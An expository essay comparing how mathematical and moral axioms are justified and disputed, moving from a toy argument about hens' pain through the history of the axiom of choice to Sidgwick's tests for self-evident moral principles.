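# Ethical and mathematical axioms: how far each can be agreed, and what follows from disputed moral premises

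## What axioms are and what a dispute over them can do

An axiom is a statement that a system of reasoning starts from, without deriving it from anything else in the system. Mathematicians have worked from axioms since Euclid, who built his geometry on a short list of them around 300 BC. Philosophers and economists have repeatedly tried to do the same in ethics, deriving conclusions about particular choices from a few moral axioms. Nearly all mathematicians accept the same starting points in practice, though it is debatable how deep that agreement goes, while moral thinkers still argue over theirs. This raises the questions of whether people could ever agree on moral axioms as they do on mathematical ones, and what happens to the conclusions drawn from moral axioms while they remain disputed.

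In the seventeenth century, some philosophers hoped to prove ethical claims the way geometers prove theorems. Baruch Spinoza laid out his *Ethics* like a geometry book, with definitions, axioms, propositions and proofs, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Benedict de Spinoza*. Philosophy Pages' *A Guide to Locke's Essay* quotes John Locke's claim that "Where there is no Property, there is no Injustice", which he held to be as certain as anything in Euclid. Locke promised to write a moral system, and his friends pressed him for it, but he never did, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Locke's Moral Philosophy*.

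### A small moral system

A toy example is enough to show how such a system works:

- Equal pains count equally, whoever has them.
- Hens feel pain.
- So a hen's pain counts as much as an equal human pain.

The top line is a moral axiom, which this report calls the equality axiom. The line about hens is a factual premise, which the example assumes is true. (A premise is any statement an argument relies on, whether an axiom, a fact or an assumed number.) The last line is the verdict, a moral conclusion that bears on a choice or policy, such as how much a farmer should spend to spare her hens an injury. The factual premise gives the axiom a case to cover. If hens felt nothing, there would be no hen's pain to weigh, and the verdict would apply to nothing.

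In mathematics, a statement derived from axioms is called a theorem. For example, one theorem of Euclid's geometry is that the angles of a triangle add up to two right angles. The steps from the axioms to a theorem are called a proof, and the hen argument is a proof with one step.

An argument is valid if its premises cannot all be true while its conclusion is false. It is sound if it is valid and its premises are true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* gives an example of a valid but unsound argument: all toasters are made of gold, everything made of gold is a time-travel device, so all toasters are time-travel devices. The hen argument is also valid, though people will dispute whether it is sound. It stays valid if one replaces pains with debts and hens with Danes, because validity depends on an argument's form.

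A proof, then, shows only that the theorem holds if the axioms do. The manual for Lean, a language in which mathematicians write proofs for a computer to check, says that a proof deserves trust only so far as its axioms are true and consistent with one another. A computer could confirm that the hen argument is valid, but that would give someone who doubted the equality axiom no reason to change their mind.

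Axioms are consistent if no contradiction follows from them. A statement is independent of a set of axioms if it can be neither proved nor refuted from them. The classic example is Euclid's parallel axiom, which in its modern form is that exactly one parallel to a given line passes through any point not on that line. Geometers spent centuries trying to prove it from the other axioms. In his 1899 lectures, David Hilbert systematically demonstrated that this is impossible. *The Frege-Hilbert Controversy*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains his method. Hilbert gave the geometrical words new meanings so that each axiom became a statement about numbers. For example, "point" could mean a pair of real numbers. If the axioms led to a contradiction, the theory of real numbers would contain one too. To show that an axiom is independent of the others, one looks for an interpretation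 in which the others are true and it is false.

Many claims are independent of the hen system. One is "It is wrong to eat eggs", since the two premises settle how pains compare but not what anyone must do about them. The system is also consistent, but consistency is easy to achieve. Someone who holds that hens feel pain but that only human pain counts also has a consistent system. Gottlob Frege, a critic of Hilbert, similarly objected that one can describe a being as intelligent, omnipresent and omnipotent without contradiction, but no such being need exist.

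That complaint came from a disagreement about what axioms are. Frege took them to be truths about a definite subject. Hilbert took them to be conditions that many different collections of things might satisfy, even, as he wrote to Frege, "love, law, chimney-sweep". Mathematicians now use the word in both ways. In *Does Mathematics Need New Axioms?* (Feferman, Friedman and colleagues, 2000), the logician Solomon Feferman separates structural axioms, which define a kind of object that keeps turning up, from foundational ones, which concern basic notions such as number and set. Structural axioms leave little to dispute. The axioms for a group (a set with an operation that behaves somewhat like addition) define what a group is, so anything that fails them is not a group. People who propose the equality axiom mean something closer to a foundational axiom, because they think pains really do count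 this way. A geometer can study both a space with one parallel and a space with many, but the farmer has only one barn to build and cannot base that decision on both the axiom and its denial.

### Self-evidence and intuition

The traditional justification for accepting an axiom without proof is that it is self-evident. Feferman quotes the Oxford English Dictionary, which still defines an axiom that way, and remarks on how far mathematicians' use of the word has moved from that definition.

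A self-evident statement is one that a person is justified in believing on understanding it, without an argument. Bedke's *Intuitionism in Ethics* distinguishes this from being obvious. It is obvious that a heavy object falls when someone drops it, but people learn this by watching objects fall. Conversely, the philosopher Robert Audi counts it as self-evident that a grandmother can give birth to her own grandchild, though most people need a moment, and the thought of surrogacy, to see it. The distinction matters in ethics. Nearly everyone finds it obvious that encouraging children to smoke is wrong, but a person could understand that statement and not be justified in believing it, presumably because she had never heard what smoking does. The moral philosopher W. D. Ross thought that the duty to keep promises was self-evident, and he compared it with the axioms of mathematics.

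An intuition is a judgement that seems true on reflection and is not inferred from other beliefs. In the stock example, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a large man off a footbridge into its path. Pushing him seems wrong to many people before they have any theory of why. Bedke reports a widespread view that intuitions resemble the way things look. A stick half in water looks bent even to someone who knows it is straight. On that view, a person can have the intuition that hens matter less than people without believing it.

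### Moral premises and factual ones

Whether hens feel pain is a question for biologists, but the premise that equal pains count equally needs a different kind of support, because no experiment on hens would show that it is true.

People can therefore disagree about a verdict because they disagree about the facts or about the axiom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* gives the example of the death penalty, which people sometimes disagree about because they hold different beliefs about its effects. Similarly, two people who share the equality axiom can disagree about hens because one of them thinks that hens feel nothing. Better evidence might reconcile them, but it would do little for two people who agree about what hens feel and disagree about the axiom. The two kinds of disagreement can be hard to tell apart. Richard Brandt, who studied the Hopi people in the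 1950s, concluded that some of their basic moral attitudes differed from those of white Americans in ways that no difference in factual belief could explain, but critics have since contested his reading.

David Hume complained in 1739 that moral writers move from "is" to "ought" without explaining how. Philosophers now use the name Hume's law for the thesis that purely factual premises never entail a moral conclusion. Without qualification, the thesis is false, as Arthur Prior showed in 1960 with an argument that Charles Pigden (2025) sets out in a review of the book *Barriers to Entailment*. The premise that tea-drinking is common in England entails that either tea-drinking is common there or every New Zealander ought to be shot. If that either-or sentence is moral, a factual premise has entailed a moral conclusion. If it is not moral, it can be combined with the claim that tea-drinking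 is *not* common in England, and these two non-moral premises entail that every New Zealander ought to be shot.

In *How to Prove Hume's Law*, Gillian Russell, the logician whose book Pigden was reviewing, saves the law by adding an exception to it. Roughly, she holds every ordinary fact fixed and varies only what ought to be the case. Purely factual premises stay true through all such variations, so if one variation makes the conclusion false, the premises do not entail it. The exception covers conclusions that no such variation can make false so long as the premises hold. The either-or sentence about tea is one, since its tea half is enough to keep it true. (In Prior's other inference, the premises taken together are not purely factual.) The exception also covers a few more substantial arguments. For example, if a farmer cannot relieve a hen's pain, then on the usual view that "ought" implies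 "can", it is not the case that she ought to.

Some philosophers, including Philippa Foot and John Searle, have rejected some form of Hume's law, but Russell's version is enough for the argument about hens. "Hens feel pain" stays true whether people ought to give that pain full weight or none, so the moral conclusion does not follow from it without a moral premise.

### When someone disputes the axiom

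Suppose one of the farmer's neighbours does not accept that equal pains count equally. The mildest consequence is that the verdict becomes conditional. Bertrand Russell thought all of pure mathematics was conditional in this way. In *The Principles of Mathematics* (1903) he held that geometers assert only that Euclid's propositions follow from Euclid's axioms, and that it takes observation to find out whether actual space obeys them. The farmer and her neighbour can likewise agree that *if* equal pains count equally and hens feel pain, a hen's pain counts as much as an equal human one. Each of them can then see what the axiom would commit them to, but the farmer still has to decide how to weigh the pain in her own barn, and unlike the geometer she has no agreed experiment to turn to.

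The neighbour may also find the verdict absurd, admit that it follows from the premises, and conclude that one of them must be false. Philosophers describe this move with the saying "one philosopher's modus ponens is another's modus tollens". Modus ponens goes from "if P, then Q" and P to Q. Modus tollens goes from "if P, then Q" and the falsity of Q to the falsity of P. Both are valid, and Jon Williamson (2022) stresses in *One philosopher's modus ponens is another's modus tollens* that nothing in logic favours one over the other.

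The same holds for people who are less than certain. If the neighbour is 90 per cent sure that the verdict is false, he must be at least 90 per cent sure that at least one premise is false. With only two premises, he must think at least one of them has a 45 per cent or greater chance of being false, though logic alone doesn't determine which. Replying that the equality axiom looks harmless won't help much, because he can answer that a premise with such a conclusion must be stronger than it looks. Williamson worries that a great many philosophical arguments can be resisted in this way, which leaves a newcomer with no opinion unable to choose between the two sides. He thinks mathematicians mostly avoid this problem because they can prove their premises from generally accepted axioms.

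However, the equality axiom also implies that a stranger's pain counts as much as a neighbour's equal pain. Someone who rejects the axiom because of what it implies about hens has to find another reason to believe this, or stop believing it. Many philosophers think moral reasoning should proceed by adjusting principles and particular judgements to each other until they fit, a state they call reflective equilibrium.

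Rejecting an axiom means giving up only the results that depend on it. The first 28 propositions of Euclid's *Elements* do not use the parallel axiom, so a geometer who rejects it can still prove that two crossing lines make equal opposite angles, but not that the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees. Similarly, suppose the farmer also believes that it is wrong to cause pain for no reason. Since hens feel pain, it follows that kicking a hen for no reason is wrong. Her neighbour can accept this even if he thinks a hen's pain counts for a hundredth of his own.

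The proof assistant Lean can automatically list every axiom a proof depends on, including those that enter through earlier results. A small proof about finding the next odd number, for example, depends on three. Moral arguments come with no such list, and people often leave their premises unstated, so it can take a lot of work to reconstruct which conclusions depend on a disputed axiom.

Even such a list would show only what one proof used, and the same verdict may follow from other premises. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that finding a flaw in an argument is not enough to reject its conclusion. The neighbour may have objected to the words "whoever has them" because he was thinking of wasps. He might still accept that equal pains count equally among animals with backbones, and since hens and people both have backbones, this weaker premise gives the same verdict. Or he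 might believe that God commands people to weigh a hen's pain as they would a person's. He and the farmer would then agree about the barn for different reasons, and they might well disagree about wasps.

A different problem arises when one person accepts two premises that conflict. Many people who like the equality axiom would also say that a human being's pain counts for more than an equal pain in an animal. If hens feel pain, and some hen's pain is equal to some person's, the two moral premises contradict each other. Nobody can keep all these claims and carry on reasoning, because anything follows from a contradiction. The manual for Lean demonstrates this by adding a false axiom and proving that two equals five. Similarly, a person who believes both that tea-drinking is common in England and that it is not can use Prior's two inferences in turn to conclude that all New Zealanders ought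 to be shot.

To be consistent, the farmer has to change at least one of her premises. She could give up the priority of human pain, or she could restrict the equality axiom to pains within a single species. Logic doesn't determine which change she should make. Without the hens, she might never have noticed the problem, because a person who believed that no animal feels pain could hold both moral premises all her life without contradicting herself.

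## The axiom of choice: how a disputed mathematical axiom became standard

In 1904 several of Europe's leading mathematicians refused to accept the axiom of choice. Fifty years later most of their successors used it routinely, although nobody had proved it. The reasons mathematicians changed their minds may interest anyone who hopes for agreement on moral axioms.

### What the axiom is

A set is a collection of things, such as numbers or other sets. According to the axiom of choice, every collection of non-empty sets has a choice function, which picks one member from each set. If the sets are {1, 2}, {5} and {7, 8, 9}, one choice function picks 1, 5 and 7. This example doesn't require the axiom, because one can pick from finitely many sets one at a time.

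With infinitely many sets, choosing from them one at a time would never finish, so one needs a rule that covers them all. Often there is one. If each set is a pair of different numbers, for example, the rule can be to take the smaller. *A Gentle Introduction to the Axiom of Choice* (Blass and Kulshreshtha, 2025) retells Bertrand Russell's example of a case with no rule. A rich man owns infinitely many pairs of shoes and infinitely many pairs of socks. If he wants his butler to display one shoe from each pair, he can ask for the left ones. But the two socks in a pair are exactly alike, so no instruction will settle which sock to take from every pair. According to the axiom, a selection of one sock from each pair still exists, even if nobody can describe it.

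### Zermelo's proof and its critics

The German mathematician Ernst Zermelo stated the axiom to prove a claim by Georg Cantor, the founder of set theory. Cantor held that every set can be well-ordered, meaning its members can be arranged so that every non-empty part of the set has a first member. The integers in their usual order are not well-ordered, because the negative ones go down forever. But Quanta Magazine's *Why Math’s Final Axiom Proved So Controversial* (2026) gives an order that works: 0, −1, 1, −2, 2 and so on. Nobody had found such an order for the real numbers, all the numbers on the number line. Cantor called his claim a law of thought in 1883 but later came to think it needed a proof.

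Zermelo's proof starts with a choice function, which picks one member from every non-empty subset of a set. Its pick from the whole set comes first, its pick from what remains comes second, and so on, past every finite position. Zermelo considered all the orderings that can be built this way and showed that any two of them agree as far as the shorter one goes. They therefore fit together into a single longest ordering. If that ordering left anything out, the function's pick from the remainder could be added to the end to make a longer one, which is impossible. So the ordering includes the whole set.

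The proof does not show what a well-ordering of the real numbers would look like. As Clarke-Doane points out in *Mathematics and Metaphilosophy*, the standard axioms are consistent with there being no formula that defines one.

Émile Borel's main complaint was that Zermelo had given no rule for making the choices. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Axiom of Choice*, Borel and his fellow French analysts René Baire and Henri Lebesgue thought a mathematical object could be said to exist only if someone could define it uniquely. Jacques Hadamard told Borel that their underlying disagreement was about whether a thing can exist without a full description. In Italy, Giuseppe Peano rejected the axiom because it did not follow from his own list of basic principles.

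Zermelo replied in 1908, in a paper that Maddy (1988) discusses in *Believing the Axioms. I*. He asked how Peano had arrived at his list of principles, and answered that Peano had evidently examined the inferences mathematicians had come to accept and seen that the principles behind them were self-evident and necessary for science. Zermelo thought the axiom of choice met both conditions. He argued that it must be self-evident because so many mathematicians had used it without stating it, though he conceded that self-evidence is partly subjective. He thought the need for it could be decided objectively, and he listed seven problems that, in his opinion, nobody could deal with without it.

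In the same year Zermelo published a list of axioms for set theory. The subject was in trouble at the time because of contradictions such as Russell's paradox, in which the set of all sets that are not members of themselves is a member of itself exactly when it is not. Maddy, drawing on the historian Gregory Moore, says that Zermelo's motive was to secure his proof, which relied on choice, the most controversial of the axioms, rather than to remove these contradictions. The set theorist Joan Bagaria told Quanta Magazine that Zermelo "was just listing all the assumptions that he needed". After some additions by others, the list became ZFC, or Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory with choice, which is now the standard foundation for mathematics. ZF is the same list without choice.

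### Two balls from one

In 1924 Stefan Banach and Alfred Tarski used the axiom of choice to prove that one can divide a solid ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them, without stretching, into two balls of the original size. Five pieces are enough. This doesn't contradict the rule that moving pieces around preserves their total volume, because some of these pieces are so scattered that they have no volume, not even zero, and so there is no total to preserve.

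A critic could still argue, like the neighbour who rejected the equality axiom because of hens, that the axiom is false because its conclusion is absurd. But doing without choice can have absurd results too. One could try to rule out the strange pieces by assuming that every set of real numbers has a well-defined length (possibly zero or infinite), which is incompatible with choice. If the real numbers are then sorted into classes, with two numbers in the same class when they differ by a fraction, there are more classes than numbers, even though each number belongs to exactly one class. Blass and Kulshreshtha consider this just as counterintuitive as the two balls. If one accepts choice instead, picking one number from each of these classes produces a set with no well-defined length.

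### How the axiom won acceptance

Maddy reports that three of the axiom's critics, Baire, Borel and Lebesgue, had relied on it without noticing. This is easy to do. For example, students learn two definitions of what it means for a function to be continuous at a point. On the first, the output stays as close as you like to its value at the point if the input stays close enough to the point. On the second, whenever a sequence of inputs approaches the point, the outputs approach the value there. Textbooks treat the two as equivalent, but the proof in one direction involves picking infinitely many numbers without a rule, and ZF alone is not enough to prove that direction.

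The choice needed here is limited to a sequence of sets of real numbers. Some critics were willing to accept the axiom for sequences of sets but rejected it for larger collections. This resembles restricting the equality axiom to animals with backbones, in that the weaker premise keeps the results the critic wants.

This compromise did not satisfy algebraists. In 1930 Bartel van der Waerden published *Modern Algebra*, an influential textbook that made heavy use of choice. His Dutch colleagues persuaded him to remove the axiom from the second edition, in 1937. According to Maddy, other algebraists protested so strongly at what was left of the subject that he restored the axiom in the third edition, in 1950.

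One result that depends on the axiom of choice is that every vector space has a basis. A vector space is a collection of things that one can add together and scale, such as arrows in a plane. A basis is a set of them from which one can build each of the others in exactly one way, and the number of members in a basis is the dimension of the space. Without choice, a vector space might have no basis, or might have two bases of different sizes, in which case it would have no definite dimension. Blass proved in 1984 that the result is equivalent to the full axiom of choice, so no weaker axiom is enough to prove it.

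Meanwhile, Kurt Gödel had shown in the 1930s that if the other axioms don't lead to a contradiction, adding choice doesn't create one. Given any universe of sets that satisfies the other axioms, he found a smaller universe inside it, built up in stages, where each set is defined in terms of sets from earlier stages. One can order these sets first by stage and then by definition, roughly as a dictionary orders words. A choice function can then pick the member of each nonempty set that comes first, so the smaller universe satisfies choice as well as the other axioms.

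In 1963 Paul Cohen showed that the other axioms do not prove choice either. He constructed a model in which they hold and choice fails. The model contains an infinite sequence of pairs of sets of real numbers, but no function that picks one set from each pair. His method relies on symmetry, and the pairs are much like Russell's socks.

After Cohen, neither side could hope for a proof from the other axioms. According to Quanta Magazine, the question then became whether the axiom was useful, and it gained much wider acceptance as a result. However, van der Waerden's experience suggests that algebraists had already accepted the axiom for its usefulness by 1950. Gödel's proof presumably made it easier for them to insist on the axiom by removing the fear that it would introduce a contradiction.

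### Believing axioms because of what follows from them

Russell had already described this way of defending axioms in a lecture in 1907. People were sure that two and two make four long before anyone derived it from axioms about sets. Russell thought that when a logician does derive it, the derivation is mainly a reason to believe the axioms. He compared this with the way scientists infer general laws from particular observations. Mayo-Wilson, in *Russell on Logicism and Coherence*, quotes a similar passage from *Principia Mathematica*, in which Russell and Alfred North Whitehead write that the most self-evident statements in mathematics usually come some way after the beginning.

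Russell thought that deriving a theorem can add to its credibility. In his view, if two statements each seem obvious and one follows from the other, both become more certain than either would be alone. He also required that axioms not lead to contradictions. Gottlob Frege's axioms had seemed to yield all of ordinary arithmetic, but they also yielded a contradiction, Russell's paradox.

This method works only if people are confident of some of the consequences before they accept the axiom. That is a problem for the axiom of choice, because it is not obvious in advance that every vector space has a basis, and the Banach–Tarski paradox, if it is evidence at all, is evidence against the axiom. Gödel proposed a stricter test, which Muñoz Pérez (2025) quotes in *On a form of intrinsic optimism in Set Theory*. He looked for "verifiable" consequences, meaning ones that mathematicians could prove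 without the new axiom but much more easily with it. He wrote that an axiom with enough of these would deserve acceptance at least in the sense in which a well-established physical theory does.

Some theorems can be proved without the axiom of choice but have shorter proofs that use it. One is Hindman's theorem: if every positive whole number is given one of finitely many colours, there is an infinite set of numbers whose members, and all sums of finitely many different members, have the same colour. Neil Hindman's original proof did not use choice, and he has suggested that it could serve to torture graduate students. He called a later proof, which uses choice twice, the shortest and prettiest he knew.

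It is less clear how much this supports the axiom. Gödel's smaller universe contains the same whole numbers as the larger one, so any statement of ordinary arithmetic provable with choice is also provable without it. Choice was therefore bound to pass every test of that kind, whether or not it is true of sets in general. Passing them shows that mathematicians can safely use choice in arithmetic, but it gives a critic who worries about the socks no reason to change her mind.

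Gödel also believed that some axioms need no such support, because they "force themselves upon us as being true". The logician George Boolos replied that he was not convinced several standard axioms, including the axiom of infinity, forced themselves on anyone.

### What mathematicians agree on

Tarski once proved that choice is equivalent to another statement about infinite sets and sent the result to a French journal. According to a story by Jan Mycielski, quoted in Arbital's *Axiom of Choice*, Lebesgue and Maurice Fréchet both rejected it without questioning the proof. Fréchet objected that an implication between two well-known truths was nothing new, while Lebesgue objected that an implication between two false statements was of no interest.

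Most agreement in mathematics is of this kind. Clarke-Doane (2014), in *Moral Epistemology*, says that mathematicians are overwhelmingly concerned with what follows from which axioms, and that very few of them seem to have a serious view about which axioms are true. Among those who do, he finds plenty of disagreement, which he uses in an argument about ethics. Some of it concerns quite basic principles:

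- Hermann Weyl rejected the least upper bound principle, on which calculus depends. (If a non-empty set of real numbers has a ceiling, meaning a number that none of its members exceeds, the principle is that it has a lowest ceiling.)
- Edward Nelson denied that every natural number has a successor, and he also rejected mathematical induction, the usual way of proving that something holds for all of them.
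- Boolos thought it reasonable to doubt that the subsets of a set always form a set. He also wrote of one very large infinite number, whose existence follows from the standard axioms, that it "probably doesn't exist".

Constructivists have a more general objection. They hold that proving something exists requires a method for finding it, and they do not assume the law of excluded middle, by which every statement is either true or false. Not all of them reject choice, however. The constructivist Errett Bishop accepted a form of it because, on his reading, asserting that every set in a collection has a member already requires a method for producing one from each, and that method gives the choice function.

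In ordinary set theory, however, choice implies the law of excluded middle, which constructivists refuse to assume. Radu Diaconescu proved this in 1975, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a version of the argument. Take any statement, such as "there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by two". Let one set contain 0, and also 1 if the statement is true. Let a second set contain 1, and also 0 if the statement is true. Let a choice function pick a number from each set. If the statement is true, the two sets are the same, so the picks must be the same. So if the picks differ, the statement is false. If the picks are the same, either 1 came from the first set or 0 came from the second, and each of these is possible only if the statement is true. Since the picks are either the same or different, the statement is either true or false.

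Constructivists therefore disagree with other mathematicians about which inferences are valid, as well as about axioms. Aberdein (2022) discusses this split in *Deep Disagreement in Mathematics* as an example of a disagreement that rational argument may not resolve. Even so, once someone specifies their rules of inference, both sides can check whether a proof follows them.

### The continuum hypothesis and the parallel postulate

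Mathematicians have not reached a similar settlement on Cantor's continuum hypothesis. Cantor proved that there are more real numbers than whole numbers, in the sense that any way of pairing them off leaves some real numbers over. His hypothesis, from 1878, is that no set of real numbers has a size between those two. If the standard axioms are consistent, they cannot refute the hypothesis, as Gödel showed, or prove it, as Cohen showed.

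Gödel thought that the continuum hypothesis was still either true or false and that mathematicians should look for new axioms to decide it. One candidate, written V = L, says that his smaller universe contains all the sets there are. It implies the continuum hypothesis. In 1938 Gödel said that it seemed to give "a natural completion" of the axioms, but he later turned against it. Maddy describes two common objections. One is that the axiom is too restrictive, because it excludes sets that are not definable in the required way. The other is that it would allow a simple definition of a set of real numbers that cannot be assigned a length. Choice already implies that such sets exist, but many set theorists find it implausible that one of them could be defined so simply.

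Other experts don't share these reactions. In *Mathematics and Metaphilosophy*, Clarke-Doane quotes Ronald Jensen, who finds V = L "a very attractive axiom", and Harvey Friedman, who says mathematicians like him have no direct intuitions about complicated sets of real numbers. Monroe Eskew points out that V = L settles nearly all mathematical questions and asks why there hasn't been a stronger push to adopt it. Both sides judge the axiom partly by its consequences, as Russell and Gödel recommended, but they disagree about which consequences are welcome. Algebraists had no such problem with the axiom of choice, since they wanted the theorems it gave them.

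Another response is to stop looking for one answer, as geometers did with Euclid's parallel postulate. They keep Euclid's geometry alongside others that have many parallels or none. Clarke-Doane thinks it would be misconceived to debate whether the postulate is true, because any geometrical reality would include spaces of each kind. Cohen came to a somewhat similar view of set theory because his method could produce such a variety of universes of sets. Gödel rejected the comparison with geometry. He argued that proving a question undecidable makes it meaningless only if the basic terms have no fixed meaning, and he thought that "set" had one.

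The axiom of choice falls somewhere between these cases. Mathematicians assume it by default and rarely mention it when they use it, but set theorists also study universes where it fails and understand them well.

### Keeping track of who needs what

In 1908 Zermelo suggested a way for both sides to carry on working: mathematicians could separate the theorems that need choice from those that don't. They have since done this in great detail. Some textbooks mark the theorems whose proofs use the axiom, and logicians have worked out how much of it many familiar results require:

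| Result | How much choice it needs |
|---|---|
| One can pick a member from each of finitely many non-empty sets | None |
| Every bounded sequence of real numbers has a subsequence that converges | None |
| The two definitions of continuity at a point are equivalent | Choice for sequences of sets of real numbers |
| Some set of real numbers has no length | More than ZF provides, but less than full choice |
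| Every vector space has a basis | Full choice |

A theorem proved with the axiom may have another proof that avoids it, so logicians test whether the theorem needs the axiom by assuming the theorem and trying to derive the axiom from it, as Blass did with vector spaces. In the 1970s Friedman began what is now called reverse mathematics, which applies this test systematically to axioms much weaker than choice. Researchers start from a small set of principles that nearly everyone accepts and work out what they must add to prove a given theorem. The result about bounded sequences, for example, needs no choice, but it is equivalent to an axiom about which collections of whole numbers form sets, so someone who doubts that axiom has to give up the theorem too.

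The proof assistant Lean can automatically list the axioms a proof uses, but the list can overstate what the theorem needs. Lean includes a form of choice as an axiom and derives the law of excluded middle from it by Diaconescu's argument. Choice is therefore listed for many proofs that use excluded middle but never pick elements from infinitely many sets.

Pelc (2009), in *Why Do We Believe Theorems?*, doubted that anyone could produce fully checked derivations for many serious theorems. In 2026, however, AI systems wrote proofs of several famous conjectures, and the proof checker Lean verified them. This established that the results follow from the axioms but did not settle which axioms to accept.

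## Sidgwick's test for self-evident moral axioms

Mathematicians came to accept the axiom of choice largely because of what they could prove with it. Moral philosophers have more often looked for self-evident axioms. Henry Sidgwick made the most careful attempt in *The Methods of Ethics*, published in 1874 and revised until his death in 1900. As a student at Cambridge he had to read William Whewell's *Elements of Morality*, and he came away thinking that moralists who relied on intuition were "hopelessly loose (as compared to mathematicians)" in their definitions and axioms.

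He also had a practical reason to want something better, as Skelton (2025) explains in *Sidgwick's Ethics*. Fellows of Trinity College had to subscribe to the Thirty-Nine Articles of the Church of England, and Sidgwick had stopped believing in the virgin birth. Staying seemed dishonest, but he also thought it was good for the college to have fellows intelligent enough to have doubts. The ordinary rules about honesty and doing good did not settle whether he should stay. He resigned in 1869, and much of the thinking behind the book came out of that decision.

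### The four conditions

Sidgwick did not trust a statement just because it seemed self-evident to him. He set out four conditions, which he thought would together give a statement the highest certainty anyone could attain:

1. Its terms are clear and precise.
2. It still seems self-evident after careful reflection.
3. It is consistent with the other statements one accepts as self-evident.
4. Nobody who is equally likely to be right denies it.

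Reflection is necessary because people can easily mistake other things for self-evidence, including, Sidgwick says, strong desires and opinions so familiar that nobody thinks to question them. His contemporaries could often see what was polite as clearly as what was right, even though etiquette is a matter of custom. He observed that other people's moral codes usually contain something just as conventional, and thought people should suspect the same of their own.

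Under the consistency condition, if two apparently self-evident rules contradict each other, at least one needs changing, and the corrected version may no longer seem self-evident. Sidgwick complained that writers on ethics often treated such contradictions as minor problems to resolve later.

His argument for the agreement condition starts from the idea that truth is the same for everyone. If you deny what I affirm, one of us has made a mistake. If I have no more reason to suspect a mistake in your mind than in mine, I can't simply assume that it is yours. Comparing the two judgements therefore reduces me, at least for a while, to "a state of neutrality". Fanselow (2011), in *Self-Evidence and Disagreement in Ethics*, borrows an example from the philosopher David Christensen. Two friends split a restaurant bill in their heads, and one gets $43 each while the other gets $45. They have done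 this many times before, and when they disagreed each was right equally often. Most people think that neither friend should now be confident in her own figure. (It would be different if one of them had drunk most of the wine.)

Skelton notes that Sidgwick elsewhere asked only for some loss of confidence, a milder demand than neutrality. Sidgwick also accepted that a statement could meet every condition and still be false, and he required only that the premises of an argument meet the conditions approximately.

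### Keeping promises

Sidgwick applied these conditions to the rules of ordinary morality. He thought that if any of these rules was an axiom, it was probably that one ought to keep one's promises.

The rule that people should keep their promises needs some clarification, but that alone did not worry Sidgwick. Most people can't define a circle, yet they recognise the definition as what they had in mind once someone explains it. Sidgwick thought people would similarly accept that both sides must understand a promise in the same way, that the recipient can cancel it, and that it cannot override a definite earlier obligation.

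Other questions are harder. Suppose the farmer promises her neighbour a dozen hens in the spring. Is she still bound if he misled or threatened her when she made the promise? What if a fox has since taken most of her flock, so that keeping the promise would hurt her far more than it would help him? What if she now believes that the hens would ruin him, though he disagrees? Sidgwick thought that conscientious people would disagree about such questions, and that even if a clear majority might accept some answers, there would be no consensus on any of them.

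Nearly everyone agrees that people ought to keep their promises, but not on which promises they ought to keep. Sidgwick concluded that people were confident in the rule because they hadn't considered the hard cases. Surveys can now test this claim about public opinion. Adding an answer for every hard case would produce a rule that many people would reject and that would be too complicated to seem self-evident.

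The duty to tell the truth also failed Sidgwick's test. Most people allow some lies, such as those told to robbers or to invalids whom the truth might shock. It is also unclear whether the duty covers only what one says or extends to what one expects others to infer from it. Skelton recounts Sidgwick's example of a man who thinks people should rest one day for every six they work, and who might try to persuade them by saying that God made the world in six days and rested on the seventh. If he does not believe this story, he is using a falsehood to lead them to what he considers the truth.

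Sidgwick examined gratitude, justice and many other duties in the same way. He concluded that no rule of common morality even looked like an axiom when considered fairly. He also noticed that people who try to settle hard cases often end up asking which answer would do the most good. This suggested to him that the common rules depend on a more basic principle about consequences.

### Sidgwick's own axioms

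Sidgwick did think that some moral principles were self-evident, but they were much more abstract than "keep your promises". The main ones were:

- Justice: if an action is right for me and wrong for you, there must be some difference between our natures or circumstances, beyond the fact that we are two different people.
- Prudence: one should care about one's good over the whole of one's life, and the mere fact that something comes later is no reason to care less about it.
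- Rational benevolence: each person ought to regard anyone else's good as much as his own, unless it is smaller, or he is less able to know it or bring it about.

Sidgwick worded these axioms carefully to meet his own demand for precision. The golden rule, "Do to others as you would have them do to you", was not precise enough, because a man who would welcome help with his sins might then offer to help others with theirs. He also found "One ought to aim at one's own good" unsatisfactory, because it is empty if "good" just means "what one ought to aim at".

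Sidgwick derived benevolence from two further statements that he found self-evident. One is that no individual's good matters more than anyone else's from the point of view of the universe. The other is that a rational being ought to aim at good in general, not just at some part of it. He had in mind the good of all sentient beings, so the equality axiom about hens and people closely resembles his. He wrote that his principles seemed as self-evident to him as the mathematical axiom that equals added to equals give equals. But he conceded that they were too abstract to settle particular cases, such as whether the farmer owes her neighbour the hens.

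Sidgwick thought that the axiom of benevolence was the foundation of utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one that produces the most happiness, counting everyone it affects. John Stuart Mill had argued that each person's happiness is a good to that person, and that the general happiness is therefore a good to everyone taken together. Sidgwick saw a gap in this argument. If Ann desires Ann's happiness and Bob desires Bob's, it does not follow that either of them desires, or ought to pursue, the happiness of both. The axiom fills this gap by requiring each to care about the other's good.

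Getting from there to utilitarianism takes at least two more premises. One is that happiness is the only thing good in itself. Sidgwick defended this separately, though he admitted that many cultivated people also value knowledge and art for their own sake. The other is that no independent duty, such as a duty to keep promises, competes with benevolence. Sidgwick meant his long examination of common morality to support this second premise.

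### Duty and self-interest

Sidgwick admitted that his system had difficulty meeting his own consistency condition. He was no more convinced that it was reasonable to aim at everyone's happiness than that it was reasonable to aim at his own. These aims can conflict. If a sailor can save a stranger only by giving up her place in a lifeboat, and the stranger has more happiness ahead of him, benevolence requires her to give it up, but self-interest favors keeping it.

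An egoist, who holds that each person should pursue only her own greatest happiness, can block the argument for utilitarianism at the start by declining to say that her happiness is good from the point of view of the universe. Sidgwick thought the distinction between one person and another was real and fundamental, and he did not see how to prove that it was irrelevant to what a person should ultimately aim at.

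If God rewarded people adequately for doing their duty, duty and self-interest would always coincide, but Sidgwick had no intuition that such a God exists. He also looked for evidence. According to Skelton, he helped found the Society for Psychical Research in 1882 partly in the hope of learning whether people survive death, but he did not believe he ever found the evidence he wanted.

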